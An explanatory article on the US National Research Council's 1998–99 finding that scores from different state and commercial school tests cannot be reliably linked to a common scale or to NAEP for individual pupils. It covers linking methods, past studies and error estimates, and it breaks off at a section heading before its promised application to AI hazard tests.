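# The US National Research Council on linking different state tests to a common scale, and what it implies for comparing AI hazard tests

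## State tests, the national assessment and the dispute of 1997

Test linking means expressing a score on one test in terms of the scale of another. In 1997 the US Congress asked whether linking could make scores from the country's many school tests comparable with each other and with a national survey of achievement. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on scientific questions, concluded in 1998 that it could not. In 1999 a second committee found that placing national questions inside state tests would not solve the problem either. Both studies arose from a dispute in Washington over whether American children should take a national test.

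### Many tests and one survey

The United States had no national school examination in the 1990s and no uniform curriculum on which to base one. The National Research Council explained in *Uncommon Measures* (1999), the first committee's final report, that officials in 50 states and about 15,000 school districts chose their own tests. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, cites a count of 48 states with statewide tests in the years before the No Child Left Behind Act, the later federal law that required annual testing. Iowa and Nebraska left testing to their districts.

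Some states wrote tests to fit their own curriculum goals. Many states and districts bought commercial tests such as the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, the Stanford Achievement Test and TerraNova. These tests looked alike, but their publishers built them from different frameworks and tried them out on different groups of children. School officials often picked a test for how it differed from its rivals.

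Suppose two children in different states take tests from different publishers and each score at the 85th percentile. The percentile is the share of pupils who scored lower in the norm group, a national sample on which the publisher tried out the test. If one publisher's sample was stronger than the other's, the same percentile takes more skill to reach, and nobody can tell from the two score reports how much more. Tests that report against a fixed standard of mastery have a similar problem, because states set the passing mark in different places. The committee used an analogy from mountaineering. A ranking shows which climber leads the party, and a fixed standard shows who has reached the summit, but neither shows how the mountain compares in height with the one another party is climbing. Comparing scores across different tests requires a link between them.

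One programme, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), did use the same measure everywhere. It is a federal survey that periodically tests a representative sample of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12, and it has produced separate results for individual states since 1990. NAEP reports results both as scores on a scale from 0 to 500 and as three achievement levels (basic, proficient and advanced), which a governing board defines for each subject and grade.

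NAEP yields no score for any single child because it uses a design called matrix sampling. Each pupil gets one booklet with two or three short blocks of questions in one subject, which take 45 to 50 minutes in all, and other pupils get different blocks. The organisers balance the booklets so that equal numbers of pupils answer every block, then pool the answers to estimate how achievement is spread across the whole group. This lets the survey cover far more of mathematics than any one child could sit through. But the National Research Council pointed out that no single booklet represents the full assessment, and two or three blocks hold too few answers to place one child on the scale. A child who knows geometry but not algebra may get a lot of geometry questions or hardly any, and such differences average out only over thousands of children. The committee thought this problem could be overcome,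 since children who took six blocks in a special study would probably get reasonably precise places on the scale, but in 1998 nobody had yet built a version of NAEP for that purpose.

### The national tests and their opponents

President Bill Clinton wanted scores for individual children. In his February 1997 State of the Union address, he challenged every state to adopt high national standards and, by 1999, to test every 4th grader in reading and every 8th grader in mathematics (printed in Education Week as *A New Nonpartisan Commitment to Education*, 1997). He argued that the basics are the same in every state, telling an audience in Georgia that "Algebra is the same in Georgia as it is in Utah," according to Education Week (1997).

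The administration called its plan the Voluntary National Tests. The National Research Council described it in *Evaluation of the Voluntary National Tests* (1999), and noted that the administration of the elder President Bush had offered something similar in 1990 under the name "America's Test". The federal government would prepare the tests but not require them. Commercial firms would distribute and score them under licence, and each test would take two 45-minute sessions on a single day. Families would then get their child's answers back beside the correct ones. The results would place each child in one of NAEP's achievement levels, so the national tests depended on a link to NAEP. Their designers could write new questions to specifications very close to NAEP's own, an advantage that nobody linking existing tests would have.

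Several states signed up early. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, named education leaders or governors in California, Kentucky, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and West Virginia, along with the Defense Department's schools.

William Goodling, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House education committee, said that "we already have plenty of testing" and promised to stop the Education Department from spending any money on the plan, Education World reported. At a Senate hearing he insisted that his opposition had nothing to do with politics, according to Government Executive (1997). The Congressional Black Caucus objected for a different reason. Its chairwoman, Maxine Waters, told Diverse: Issues In Higher Education that misuse of tests had already harmed poor and minority children and that the proposal had no enforceable safeguard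 against more of it. Her concern had some basis, because although the Education Department said it did not intend the scores for decisions about individual pupils, such as who repeats a grade, its plan let states and districts use them as they wished. Chester Finn, an education analyst at the Hudson Institute, thought that if the plan failed, the blame would lie with "liberals who hate the word 'testing' and conservatives who hate the word 'national'".

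Neither side disputed that parents and officials would benefit from results they could compare. Advocates of the national tests held that only a new test could provide them. According to the National Research Council, opponents suggested that statistical links among existing tests might provide them instead. With linking, children would take no extra exam, states would keep the tests they had chosen and paid for, and the federal government would not have to write a test. State officials also showed some interest. In a survey of NAEP's constituents, two-thirds said their states would pay to link their own assessments to NAEP, although they were unwilling to pay for most of the other services on offer.

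Negotiations between the White House and Congress halted the writing of test questions in late September 1997 and ended in a spending bill, which Congress passed as *Public Law 105-78* (1997). The law gave control of the tests to NAEP's governing board, banned spending on trying them out with pupils, and ordered a study of linking. The magazine WORLD, in *A zero on national tests*, presented the study as part of a compromise with Goodling, in which a scale linking the existing state tests would give the president the data he wanted without extending the Education Department's power. Clinton called the deal a breakthrough for national tests in *The President's Radio Address* of 22 November 1997. The governing board then moved the first full administration from spring 1999 to March 2001.

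### The question and the committee

Section 306 of the law called for a study of whether anyone could develop "an equivalency scale" for comparing scores from commercial tests and state assessments with each other and with NAEP. The interim report was due on 15 June 1998 and the final one on 1 September, less than ten months after the law was enacted.

Congress addressed the request to the National Academy of Sciences, a private, non-profit society of scholars that has had a duty to advise the government since Congress chartered it in 1863. The National Research Council, which the Academy organised in 1916, does most of this work. It appoints a committee of unpaid specialists, helped by a professional staff, to review the research, hear from interested parties and write a report. Outside experts criticise the draft in confidence before the Council publishes it.

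The National Research Council assigned this study to a committee of 14, led by Paul Holland of the University of California, Berkeley. Most members worked at universities, and others came from the research organisation RAND, Colorado's education department and the organisation that runs the American law school admission test. The Education Department, which had launched the national tests, paid for the work. The committee took no position on whether the country should have such tests.

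The committee had to decide what Congress meant, because the law mentions only "test scores" and gives no purpose for comparing them. In *Purpose and Scope of the Study*, a chapter of the National Research Council's interim report, the committee assumed that Congress saw linking as a possible substitute for the national tests. A substitute would have to do what those tests were meant to do, so the committee asked whether individual pupils' scores from different tests could be put on one scale, and whether parents could interpret those scores using NAEP's achievement levels. This set a demanding standard, since a conversion can be accurate enough for a state's average and still put many of its pupils at the wrong point on the scale.

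### How a link works

A *link* is a statistical rule that expresses a score on one test on the scale of another. The committee introduced the idea with the example of temperature. An American in Europe who hears that it is 30 degrees outside needs to know that this means a hot day, not two degrees below freezing. The formula $F = 32 + 1.8\,C$ converts 30 degrees Celsius to 86 degrees Fahrenheit.

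The simplest link between tests has the same shape: multiply by one constant and add another. The constants come from the average score on each test and from its *standard deviation* (SD), the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Where scores follow the familiar bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one SD of the average and about 95 per cent within two. If $x$ is a score on test A, the linked score $y$ on test B is

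$$y = \mu_B + \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}\,(x - \mu_A)$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two averages and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ the two SDs. The formula measures how many SDs a score lies from the average of its own test, and returns the score that lies equally far from the average of the other.

In an invented example, test A has an average of 50 and an SD of 10, and test B has an average of 270 and an SD of 35. (On the NAEP scale, the SD within a grade is about 30 to 35 points.) A pupil who scores 60 on test A is one SD above the average. The linked score on test B is $270 + 3.5 \times 10 = 305$, which is also one SD above the average.

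The analogy with temperature is limited. The 32 and the 1.8 are fixed by definition, so 35 degrees Celsius is always 95 degrees Fahrenheit. The constants in a test link are estimates from particular groups of pupils, and another group would give somewhat different ones. The National Research Council stressed that some error of this kind remains even when two tests match perfectly in content and format.

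Tests that don't match create a worse problem, because they can rank the same students differently. Two thermometers respond to the same quantity, so they put any two days in the same order. But two mathematics tests may give different weight to algebra and computation, so a girl who beats her classmate on one may lose to him on the other. The formula above cannot fix this, because it stretches and shifts the scores without reordering them.

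*Correlation* measures how far two sets of scores agree in this respect. It runs from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (high scores on one test go with low scores on the other). When Virginia changed test publishers in 1997, a sample of 596 pupils took both the old and the new 8th-grade mathematics test, and the correlation was .81. The committee called this high but thought it still reflected some substantive differences between the tests. In the invented example, a correlation of .81 would mean that pupils with identical scores on test A scatter on test B with an SD of about 20 points ($35 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.81^2}$), more than half the SD among all pupils.

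Virginia had one group of pupils take both tests. This is the most direct way to collect data for a link, but pupils get tired, and the first test may reveal something about the second. Researchers can instead split a large group at random and give each half a different test. Or they can give two groups different tests plus a shared third one, called an anchor test, and use it to link the two tests. The anchor has to cover the same content as the tests it connects.

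### Forms of linking

Specialists classify links by how much the two tests have in common. *Equating* applies to forms of a single test that share a blueprint, have about the same difficulty and reliability, and are given under the same conditions for the same purposes. It makes their scores interchangeable. The SAT, the American college admission test, has a new form at each major sitting, and equating makes a 600 mean much the same on all of them. The formula above is the linear version of equating. The equipercentile version matches the whole distribution, so the score at the 70th percentile of one form counts as equal to the score at the 70th percentile of the other. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a chapter of the field's standard handbook, reserves "equating" for forms of one test and "linking" for distinct tests, but the committee used "linking" for both.

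*Calibration* links tests that share a framework but differ in length, difficulty or reliability. For example, a publisher might put a short screening version of a test on the same scale as the full test.

*Projection* uses regression to predict the average score on one test for pupils with a given score on another. It does not assume that the tests measure the same thing, and it works in only one direction. With a correlation of .81, the pupil who scored 60 on test A would get a projected score of about 298 on test B, where the linear link gave 305. Projecting 298 back onto test A gives about 57, not 60, because each projection pulls the score towards the average. Projected scores therefore vary less than real ones. The National Research Council warned that careless use of the method could put many fewer pupils in NAEP's advanced range, and fewer below basic, than their real scores would.

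*Moderation*, the weakest form of linking, is used for tests with different specifications that were taken by different groups of pupils. It aligns the two distributions of results using statistics or expert judgment. The committee considered such links valid only for very general comparisons.

### Reliability and validity

*High Stakes* (1999), a companion study by the National Research Council on the uses of tests, describes a test as having high *reliability* if a pupil who takes it twice gets nearly the same score. Linking does not improve reliability, so a score from a short, unreliable test keeps its large margin of error after conversion to the scale of a long, reliable one. People who see only the converted score may forget that.

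Under strict equating, no pupil should have a reason to prefer one form of a test to another, so forms that differ in reliability cannot be strictly equated. Specialists on equating give the example of a pupil who expects to fail and can choose between two forms. The pupil should take the less reliable one, because it offers a better chance of passing by luck. Bad luck could also lower the score, but this pupil has little to lose.

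*Validity* is the extent to which the evidence supports the interpretation that people put on a score. For a link, the National Research Council defined it as the extent to which people can interpret scores from one test in the same way as scores from the other. The substitute for the national tests needed a *common scale*, on which a given score supports the same inference about a pupil whichever test it came from. Arithmetic cannot establish such a scale, because the formula uses only averages and standard deviations, which any two sets of scores have. The committee's extreme case was a link between a reading test and a mathematics test. The formula would give every pupil who took the reading test a mathematics score, but nobody could say what that score meant.

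## Attempts to link tests from 1972 to 1998

The first committee could check its ideas about linking against 25 years of attempts. In its final report, the National Research Council tabulated twelve studies from 1972 to 1998. Some researchers wanted a score for each pupil, while others needed only the average for a state or country. Most of the later studies tried to link another test to NAEP. On the NAEP scale, an error of 0.1 standard deviations is about 3 points.

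### Eight reading tests on one scale

Congress had asked for a common scale once before, in the early 1970s, to find out how much pupils gained under Title I, the federal programme that funds schooling for poor children. Schools measured progress with different commercial tests, so the US Office of Education paid about $1 million for the Anchor Test Study to link them. The organisers chose reading because it was central to Title I and they expected reading tests to be easier to link than tests of other subjects.

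*Anchor Test Study*, the user's manual by Bianchini and Loret (1974), covers eight reading tests for grades 4 to 6, in editions from 1964 to 1971. These eight made up almost 90 per cent of the reading tests that states were then using. About 200,000 pupils took part in setting new national norms for one of the eight, the Metropolitan Achievement Test. To link the tests, the researchers had 21 groups of about 5,000 pupils each take two tests, in different combinations. They used the paired results to convert scores on the other seven tests to the Metropolitan scale. A teacher could then look up a pupil's raw score on one test in a table and find the equivalent on another.

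The committee accepted that these links were close enough to give comparable scores in vocabulary and reading comprehension, and it regarded the study as a model for developing links. But the study had two weaknesses that came up again in later work. The links were much the same for boys and girls but not for different racial groups, so one conversion table could not be right for everybody. The tables were also out of date when they appeared, mainly because the publishers had changed their tests, and the study would have had to be repeated for every new test.

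In 1996 California tried something similar. The legislature wanted to let school districts choose a test from an approved list and still be able to compare their schools, so it told the state's education department to develop a comparability scale. The committee described what followed in its interim report, which the National Academies published in 1998. California considered either linking a short list of commercial tests, as the Anchor Test Study had done, or creating a new reference test that covered the state's whole curriculum and linking all the other tests to it. The department had more than 40 tests to compare. Many experts said that satisfactory links were not possible, partly because the achievement tests of the 1990s differed more in content and format than the reading tests of the 1970s had. California dropped the plan and chose one commercial test for all its schools.

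A smaller study in Connecticut had the advantage of similar tests. Behuniak and Tucker (1992) wanted to give the federal government nationally comparable scores without making pupils sit a second test. They compared two commercial tests with the state's curriculum objectives, picked the closer one (again the Metropolitan) and gave it to pupils who also took the Connecticut Mastery Test. The two sets of scores correlated as highly as the tests' reliabilities allowed. Even so, the link changed somewhat over two years, and the researchers expected it to keep changing because teachers were following state standards that matched the state's own test better than the commercial one. The committee regretted that the study reported no results for separate groups of pupils, since the Anchor Test Study had had problems with such results.

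### Matching state results to NAEP

Once NAEP began to produce results for individual states in 1990, a participating state had two sets of 8th-grade mathematics results, one from its own test, which nearly every pupil took, and one from NAEP, which tested a sample of about 2,500. Matching percentiles is the easiest way to link the two, because no pupil has to take both tests.

Ercikan tried this in four states that used closely related commercial tests from a single publisher, which had already put them on a common scale. If the method worked, the four links should have agreed. The National Research Council reported that a score of 56 on the publisher's scale, about the average for 8th graders, became 254 on the NAEP scale in one state and 260, 268 and 274 in the others. These results differ from each other by about 0.18 to 0.6 standard deviations. A pupil at the 50th percentile nationally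 by the first state's link would be between the 57th and 72nd percentiles by the other three.

Linn and Kiplinger (1994), in *Linking Statewide Tests to the National Assessment of Educational Progress*, described the same disagreement among high scorers, where a score of 90 converted to anywhere from 305 to 325 on the NAEP scale, depending on the state. They estimated that sampling error could account for only a couple of points, so something other than chance separated the states, but Ercikan's data could not show what. The versions of the test differed, none matched NAEP's content closely, and the pupils and their motivation may have differed too.

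In their own study, Linn and Kiplinger tested whether a link would stay accurate over time. They obtained 8th-grade mathematics results from four other state programmes for 1990 and 1992. Between 11,000 and 80,000 pupils took each state's test each year. Linn and Kiplinger built a link for each state from the 1990 results, used it to convert the state's 1992 scores, and compared the predicted NAEP results with the real ones.

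The predictions were fairly good near the middle of the distribution. Predicted state averages missed the real ones by 1 to 4 points, and errors at the median ran from 0 to 5 points, which corresponds to the committee's range of 0.0 to 0.15 SD for drift over two years. Predictions were worse at the ends. In one state, which had just switched to a new form of its test, the predicted score at the 95th percentile was 307 and the actual score was 317, an error of almost 0.3 SD. Linn and Kiplinger concluded that such a link could give a reasonable estimate of a state's average but should not be used to compare its strongest or weakest pupils.

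Two of the four states had recorded each pupil's sex, so the researchers could build separate links for boys and girls. In one of these states, a score at the 10th percentile of the state test converted to 213 on the NAEP scale by the boys' link and 202 by the girls' link, a gap of roughly 0.3 SD and several times what chance would produce. At the 95th percentile the gap was only 3 points. (The study's abstract puts the gap at the top of the scale, which looks like a slip, since the tables and discussion put it at the bottom.) The gap means that a boy and a girl with the same low score on the state test would, on average, get different scores on NAEP. It doesn't mean that boys were better at mathematics.

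Differences in content were an obvious possible cause of the gap between boys and girls. In a separate study, Bond and Jaeger had asked mathematics specialists to sort the questions of three commercial tests into NAEP's five content areas, and the specialists put a disproportionate number in numbers and operations. Linn and Kiplinger therefore built the links again, using only NAEP's scores for numbers and operations. This should have narrowed the gap if the mismatch in content had caused it, but the gap stayed about the same size. Linn and Kiplinger still thought that tests built on a common framework would link much better.

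The committee concluded that matching distributions was the wrong method for this task. It works when the two tests have the same format and content, pupils are randomly assigned to one or the other, and everyone takes them at the same time under the same conditions. Neither Ercikan nor Linn and Kiplinger could meet these requirements. States gave their tests at a different time from NAEP and sometimes excused pupils with disabilities, so even the two groups of pupils differed slightly.

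Kentucky tried a coarser version, looking for cut-off points on the NAEP scale that would put the same share of pupils in each of four categories as its own test did. Schools' averages on the two tests correlated at .74 to .79, considerably lower than is usual for equated tests.

### Links from pupils who took both tests

Because of these results, researchers turned to projection, which uses regression to predict pupils' scores on one test from their scores on another. It needs a sample of pupils who have taken both tests. Researchers can also let the prediction vary between groups of pupils. This makes it more accurate for a state as a whole but awkward for individuals, since two children with the same score would get different results if they belonged to different groups.

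In *Projecting to the NAEP Scale*, Williams, Billeaud and colleagues (1995) wanted to estimate how North Carolina would have done on NAEP in a year when it was not given there. They gave 2,824 pupils from 99 schools a booklet with 78 questions from a short form of the state's 8th-grade mathematics test and two blocks of published NAEP questions. Some pupils answered the NAEP questions first and others the state's, and the order affected their performance. Tiredness or lack of motivation also affected how some pupils did.

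The state's test followed its own curriculum and did not match NAEP closely, yet the link predicted the state's average and quartiles with only modest error. Williams and colleagues also used the link to project averages for school districts, which NAEP did not report. These varied about as widely as state averages had on NAEP in 1992. A later article by Williams, Rosa and colleagues (1998), also called *Projecting to the NAEP scale*, compared such projections with the state's actual NAEP results from 1996.

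Separate links for two ethnic groups in North Carolina differed by about 0.28 SD. The committee thought that part of this difference might come from the method, because regression pulls each predicted score towards the average of the pupil's own group. Two groups with different averages will therefore get different predictions from the same score, even when the tests measure the same thing. The committee allowed for this and compared each group's link with the combined link that the state would actually use. It still found an average difference of at least 0.1 to 0.2 SD, or 3 to 7 points on the NAEP scale, and this error would apply to nearly every pupil in the group.

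The most precise link in the committee's table connected NAEP to the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, the entrance test for the US armed forces. The forces wanted to compare their recruits' mathematics with that of American 12th graders. In 1992 Bloxom and colleagues gave NAEP questions to 8,239 applicants who were also taking the entrance test for real. The entrance test has no proper geometry section, but the researchers predicted NAEP scores from all ten of its parts, and the mechanics questions covered some of the same ground. As a check, they built separate links for low-scoring and high-scoring applicants. The committee put the differences between the two at about 0.02 standard deviations, less than one point on the NAEP scale.

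But the link placed the applicants much too low on the NAEP scale, judging by how they compared with other young Americans on the entrance test. The researchers suspected that the applicants had put little effort into the NAEP questions because they knew the answers would not affect their applications. If so, the link precisely predicted how applicants perform on a test that doesn't matter to them. The statistical checks could not have caught this, since low effort on NAEP affected low-scoring and high-scoring applicants alike. The error came to light only because the entrance test had its own national norms.

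Virginia changed test publishers in 1997. It linked the old and new tests in mathematics, reading and language, but not in some subjects where it considered their content too different for a link to be useful. It then used the previous year's scores on the old test to predict the results of the first full year of the new one. The National Research Council reported that the predictions matched the actual results well for the state as a whole, but that there was substantial variation among districts.

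### Links to international surveys

Researchers also linked NAEP to surveys that compare countries. Two teams separately linked it to the International Assessment of Educational Progress, which tested 13-year-olds in 1991. Beaton and Gonzalez had no pupils who had taken both tests, so they converted the scores by matching the American averages and standard deviations on each test. Pashley and Phillips had 1,609 American 8th graders take both tests in 1992 and used projection. When they checked their link on American pupils, the predicted share at each NAEP achievement level was within 1 to 3 percentage points of the actual share. The two tests were fairly similar in construction and scoring, which helped.

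The links were then used to estimate how pupils in other countries would do by NAEP's standards. Linn and Kiplinger compared the results:

| Country and NAEP level | Beaton and Gonzalez (matching) | Pashley and Phillips (projection) |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, proficient or above | 10.7% | 10.4 to 13.0% |
| Korea, proficient or above | 52.2% | 38.2 to 43.1% |
| Taiwan, proficient or above | 54.1% | 34.6 to 39.3% |
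| Taiwan, advanced | 24.4% | 5.3 to 7.5% |

Spanish and American pupils both answered 55 per cent of the international questions correctly on average, and the two links agree for Spain. They diverge for Korea and Taiwan, where pupils averaged 73 per cent. The two teams used different data, but much of the divergence is to be expected from their methods. Unlike matching, projection pulls predictions towards the average of the American sample it was built on, so the choice of method matters more for countries further from the American average. The two estimates for advanced pupils in Taiwan differed by a factor of more than three. Without Taiwanese results on NAEP itself, nobody could tell which estimate was more accurate.

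The second international link connected the 1996 NAEP results to the 1995 Third International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS). NCES, the statistics office of the Education Department, used it to compare 8th graders in 44 states and other jurisdictions with those in 41 nations. There was too little money to have one group of pupils take both tests, so this link also relied on matching distributions. The technical report, *Linking the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) and the Third International ...* (Johnson, 1998), appeared in a series for tentative results.

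Minnesota provided a good check on this link because it had taken part in TIMSS separately and its results were not used to build the link. In mathematics, the link predicted that 6 per cent of Minnesota's pupils would be in the top tenth internationally and 62 per cent in the top half. The actual figures were 7 and 57 per cent. In science, it predicted 16 and 69 per cent, and the actual figures were 20 and 67. The National Research Council found these matches encouraging, but they came from one state and one grade, and results from elsewhere were not yet available.

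### The error in one pupil's score

All these checks compared averages or percentages for large groups. The substitute for the national tests needed a score for each child, and errors are much larger for individual scores than for group results.

Virginia's two mathematics tests, with their correlation of .81, show how large. When a researcher predicts one score from the other by regression, the typical size of the error, in SDs of the predicted test, depends only on the correlation $r$:

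$$\text{error} = \sqrt{1 - r^2} = \sqrt{1 - 0.81^2} \approx 0.59$$

If the errors follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of them are smaller than 1.96 times this figure, or about 1.15 SD. A pupil predicted to score exactly average could therefore score anywhere from the 13th to the 87th percentile. On a scale with an SD of 35 points, the interval extends about 40 points either side of the prediction.

The interval remains wide even at higher correlations. It extends about 0.85 SD either way at a correlation of .90, and about 0.61 SD at .95.

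McLaughlin (1998) measured the same kind of error on NAEP itself. He looked up the state test scores of pupils in four states who had been in the 1996 NAEP mathematics sample, and used them to predict each pupil's NAEP score. There were eight samples, one for grade 4 and one for grade 8 in each state, and each had between 1,852 and 2,444 pupils. NAEP's own measurement error had an SD of 9 or 10 points in three of the states and 12.5 in the fourth. The link added a prediction error with an SD of 16 to 20 points. These errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and McLaughlin put the total at 18 to 22 points.

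The resulting 95 per cent interval was more than 70 points wide. The committee's table gives this full width as almost 2.0 SD, so the error is about 1 SD either way, slightly less than the 1.15 SD from the Virginia correlation. The two results are close, even though the Virginia one comes from two commercial tests and this one from four states' tests and NAEP. A NAEP measurement error of 9 or 10 points would by itself give an interval of 35 to 40 points, and linking roughly doubled that. McLaughlin concluded that the links could not support NAEP scores for individuals, however reliable the state's test was. He also found that pupils with the same state score had different predicted NAEP scores depending on their school district and on whether they belonged to a minority.

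An interval of this size is wider than NAEP's achievement levels. In 8th-grade mathematics, the proficient level began at 294 and the advanced level at 331, a range of 37 points. If a pupil's predicted score is 312, in the middle of that range, and the error has an SD of 20 points, the chance that the pupil's NAEP score falls outside the proficient range is more than one in three. For a pupil whose predicted score is near either boundary, the chance is about one in two.

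Waltman (1997) used two methods to link NAEP's achievement levels to the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, using data from Iowa 4th graders who had taken both tests. In the first, judges read NAEP's description of each level and decided which Iowa scores matched it. Their standards were more lenient than NAEP's, so more pupils reached every level. In the second, she matched percentiles, and the resulting percentages at each level held up reasonably well across different types of community. With either method, however, the same pupil was often at different levels on the two tests. At the advanced level, the classifications differed for two-thirds or more of the pupils.

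Parents would have found such scores hard to use. In its interim report, the committee imagined an honest report on a 4th grader named Sally, who had a reasonably good score on her state's reading test. It would show that of 100 pupils with the same score, 10 are likely to be below basic, 60 basic, 28 proficient and 2 advanced. The National Academies warned that having to issue such ambiguous reports might defeat one of the main purposes of linking, to give families clear information about their own children.

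### Why averages did better

A link can predict a group's average score accurately even when its predictions for most individual pupils are wrong, because many of the errors cancel. If the prediction for one pupil typically misses by 20 points and the errors are independent, the predicted average misses by about 4 points for a class of 25 and by less than half a point for 2,500 pupils.

Averaging over many pupils does not remove errors that they share. If a state's curriculum prepares pupils better for one of the two tests, a link from another state will be wrong for all its pupils in the same direction, and testing more of them will not reduce the error. This is probably why Linn and Kiplinger could predict a state's average to within a few points, while Ercikan's four links differed by up to 20 points. Linn and Kiplinger applied each link to the state it came from, two years later. Ercikan's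 comparison shows what would have happened if one state had used another's link.

According to the National Research Council committee's table, the Anchor Test Study's scale was accurate for individuals but would have been less accurate for schools and districts. The same distinction may explain this odd result. The differences between racial groups might be small compared with the ordinary error in one child's score, but in a school where most pupils belong to one group, they would all push the average in the same direction.

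The committee suggested that anyone building a link should first decide how accurate it must be, and gave two example targets. One was to estimate a district's average with a standard error below 0.05 SD. At Virginia's correlation of .81, about 140 pupils would be enough, provided their errors shared no common bias. The other was to decide correctly, for at least 95 per cent of pupils, whether each was at or above NAEP's proficient level. If the cut-off is at the median and scores are bell-shaped, a link misclassifies a share $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of pupils, where $r$ is the correlation between the two tests. At a correlation of .81, that is one pupil in five. Meeting the 95 per cent target would take a correlation of about .99, which even two forms of the same test would be unlikely to reach.

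## The first committee's verdict of 1998 and its reasons

The committee was appointed in January 1998 and had about five months until its first deadline. In June it published its interim report, the National Research Council's *Equivalency and Linkage of Educational Tests* (1998), and told Congress that linking the different state tests to a common scale was not feasible. Education Week observed that many people in the administration and in education had been arguing this for years. The conclusion suited supporters of the national tests, but the National Research Council said the committee had reached it "with some reluctance", because a technical solution would have let states keep their own tests and still given parents national comparisons.

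The interim report considered all the existing tests together. For the final report, *Uncommon Measures*, the committee asked whether a smaller set of tests would be easier to link, and it looked more closely at the obstacles to reporting pupils' scores on the NAEP scale. According to the National Research Council, the committee's optimism on both questions was "not much higher".

### The four conclusions

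The committee reached the first two conclusions in June and added the other two in the final report:

1. It is not feasible to compare "the full array" of current commercial and state achievement tests with one another on a single scale.
2. It is not feasible to report individual pupils' scores from this full array on the NAEP scale, or to convert them into NAEP's achievement levels.
3. Under limited conditions, a link between two tests may be possible to calculate, but several factors affect the validity of what people infer from the linked scores. These include the tests' content, format and margins of error, their intended and actual uses, and the consequences of the results. When two tests differ on any of these, some limited interpretations may be defensible and others not.
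4. Links between most existing tests and NAEP "will be problematic" if their purpose is to report individual pupils' scores on the NAEP scale and in achievement levels. Unless a test is very similar to NAEP in content, format and uses, its link is likely to be unstable and may mislead.

The National Research Council's companion report on the Voluntary National Tests summed up the study in one sentence that left out the third conclusion. It said only that a common scale would not be feasible and neither would linking individual scores to NAEP. The full verdict is narrower. The first two conclusions concern all existing tests together, and the second and fourth concern scores for individual pupils. None of the four rules out linking two similar tests, or linking two tests only to compare groups. The committee warned that cutting the number of tests would not help by itself, because the remaining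 tests would still have to be very similar.

### What the committee meant by "feasible"

The committee defined a feasible link as one that is both valid and practical. A link is valid if it supports the conclusions that people will draw from the linked scores, and practical if somebody can calculate it at a reasonable cost and with manageable work.

The committee considered practicality but had no time to study costs properly before its interim report. The Anchor Test Study had cost more than $1 million for eight reading tests, and the committee assumed that a new project would cost substantially more because tests had become more varied and changed more often. Linking $n$ tests to each other takes $n(n-1)/2$ links, so 15 tests need 105, and California's 40 or more would have needed at least 780. The National Research Council noted that each pair would require its own data, analysis and checks.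 Linking each of the 15 tests to one reference test instead would take only 15 links, but the obvious reference was NAEP, which had its own problems.

More money could have solved some of these problems but would not have made the links valid. Anyone can calculate a link between two tests, even between reading and mathematics. The committee worried more about less extreme cases, in which the linked scores look sensible. If a state links a test of computation to a test with a lot of algebra, every pupil gets a plausible score on the new scale, and nobody can tell from the scores which pupils the link has misplaced.

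The committee looked for three kinds of evidence that a link was valid: similar content, a high correlation between the two tests, and a link that stays the same across groups of pupils. Robert Mislevy, whose 1992 work the committee used, had described the central challenges of linking as determining how evidence from different tests is related and interpreting that evidence correctly. The National Academy of Education's *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems* (2020) lists both as remaining challenges.

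### Content

A test lasting a few minutes could cover every rule for capital letters in English, but no test can cover all of 8th-grade mathematics or 4th-grade reading. Test makers therefore draw a small sample from the subject and use it to infer how well a pupil knows the rest. If a pupil misses 10 of the 20 words on a vocabulary test, the result matters mainly because we can infer that the pupil would also miss about half of the thousands of words from which the 20 were drawn.

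The National Research Council divided test development into three stages. The makers first write a framework, which describes the part of the subject the test will represent. They then write specifications (also called a blueprint), which set the types of question and the number on each topic. Finally, they choose the questions. Two tests can differ at any stage. For instance, NAEP and the international survey TIMSS had very similar mathematics frameworks, but NAEP's specifications included questions for pupils to answer with a calculator and TIMSS's did not.

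Forms of the SAT can be equated because they share both framework and specifications. A new test that followed NAEP's framework but used a different mix of question types would be harder to link to NAEP, because some groups of pupils might do better on one type than on another. Most of the tests Congress wanted to compare differed in both framework and specifications.

Tests of the same subject could differ greatly in content. One state's 8th-grade mathematics test might consist mostly of number operations such as multiplication and division, while another's might stress patterns and preparation for algebra. One 4th-grade reading test might emphasise vocabulary and basic comprehension, and another the critical evaluation of an author's themes. The committee distinguished four skills that reading tests emphasise: recognising words, understanding a passage, knowing what words mean, and finding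 and combining information from several texts. The correlations between scores on these skills are only low to moderate, so two reading tests can rank the same children differently.

An invented example shows how teaching can affect the link between two tests. Test A has 30 questions on computation and 10 on algebra, and test B has 10 on computation and 30 on algebra. Ann's class has spent the year on computation, and she can answer 90 per cent of computation questions but only 50 per cent of algebra questions. Ben's class has spent more time on algebra, and he can answer 60 per cent of computation questions and 80 per cent of algebra questions.

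| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 27 + 5 = 32 | 9 + 15 = 24 |
| Ben | 18 + 8 = 26 | 6 + 24 = 30 |

Ann beats Ben by 6 points on test A and loses to him by 6 on test B. Any link that converts higher scores on A into higher scores on B will place Ann above Ben on B too. That order would be wrong even if researchers had built the link from perfect data on a million other pupils.

The same thing happens to whole groups. The committee gave the example of boys who do better on word problems and girls who do better at solving equations. If two tests contain different proportions of each, a single formula will underestimate one sex's scores and overestimate the other's. States also introduce algebra at different points in middle school, so pupils from two states who get the same score on a commercial test may have different expected scores on NAEP.

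Tests also sample a subject differently depending on their purpose. The makers of a test that ranks pupils need to separate them quickly, so they cover few topics and choose mostly questions of medium difficulty. A state test for judging schools usually covers more topics and includes complex tasks, partly because the state wants teachers to teach all of them. Such tests can differ in difficulty too, and the committee thought a link between tests with markedly different ranges of difficulty would be hard to defend.

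### Format and scoring

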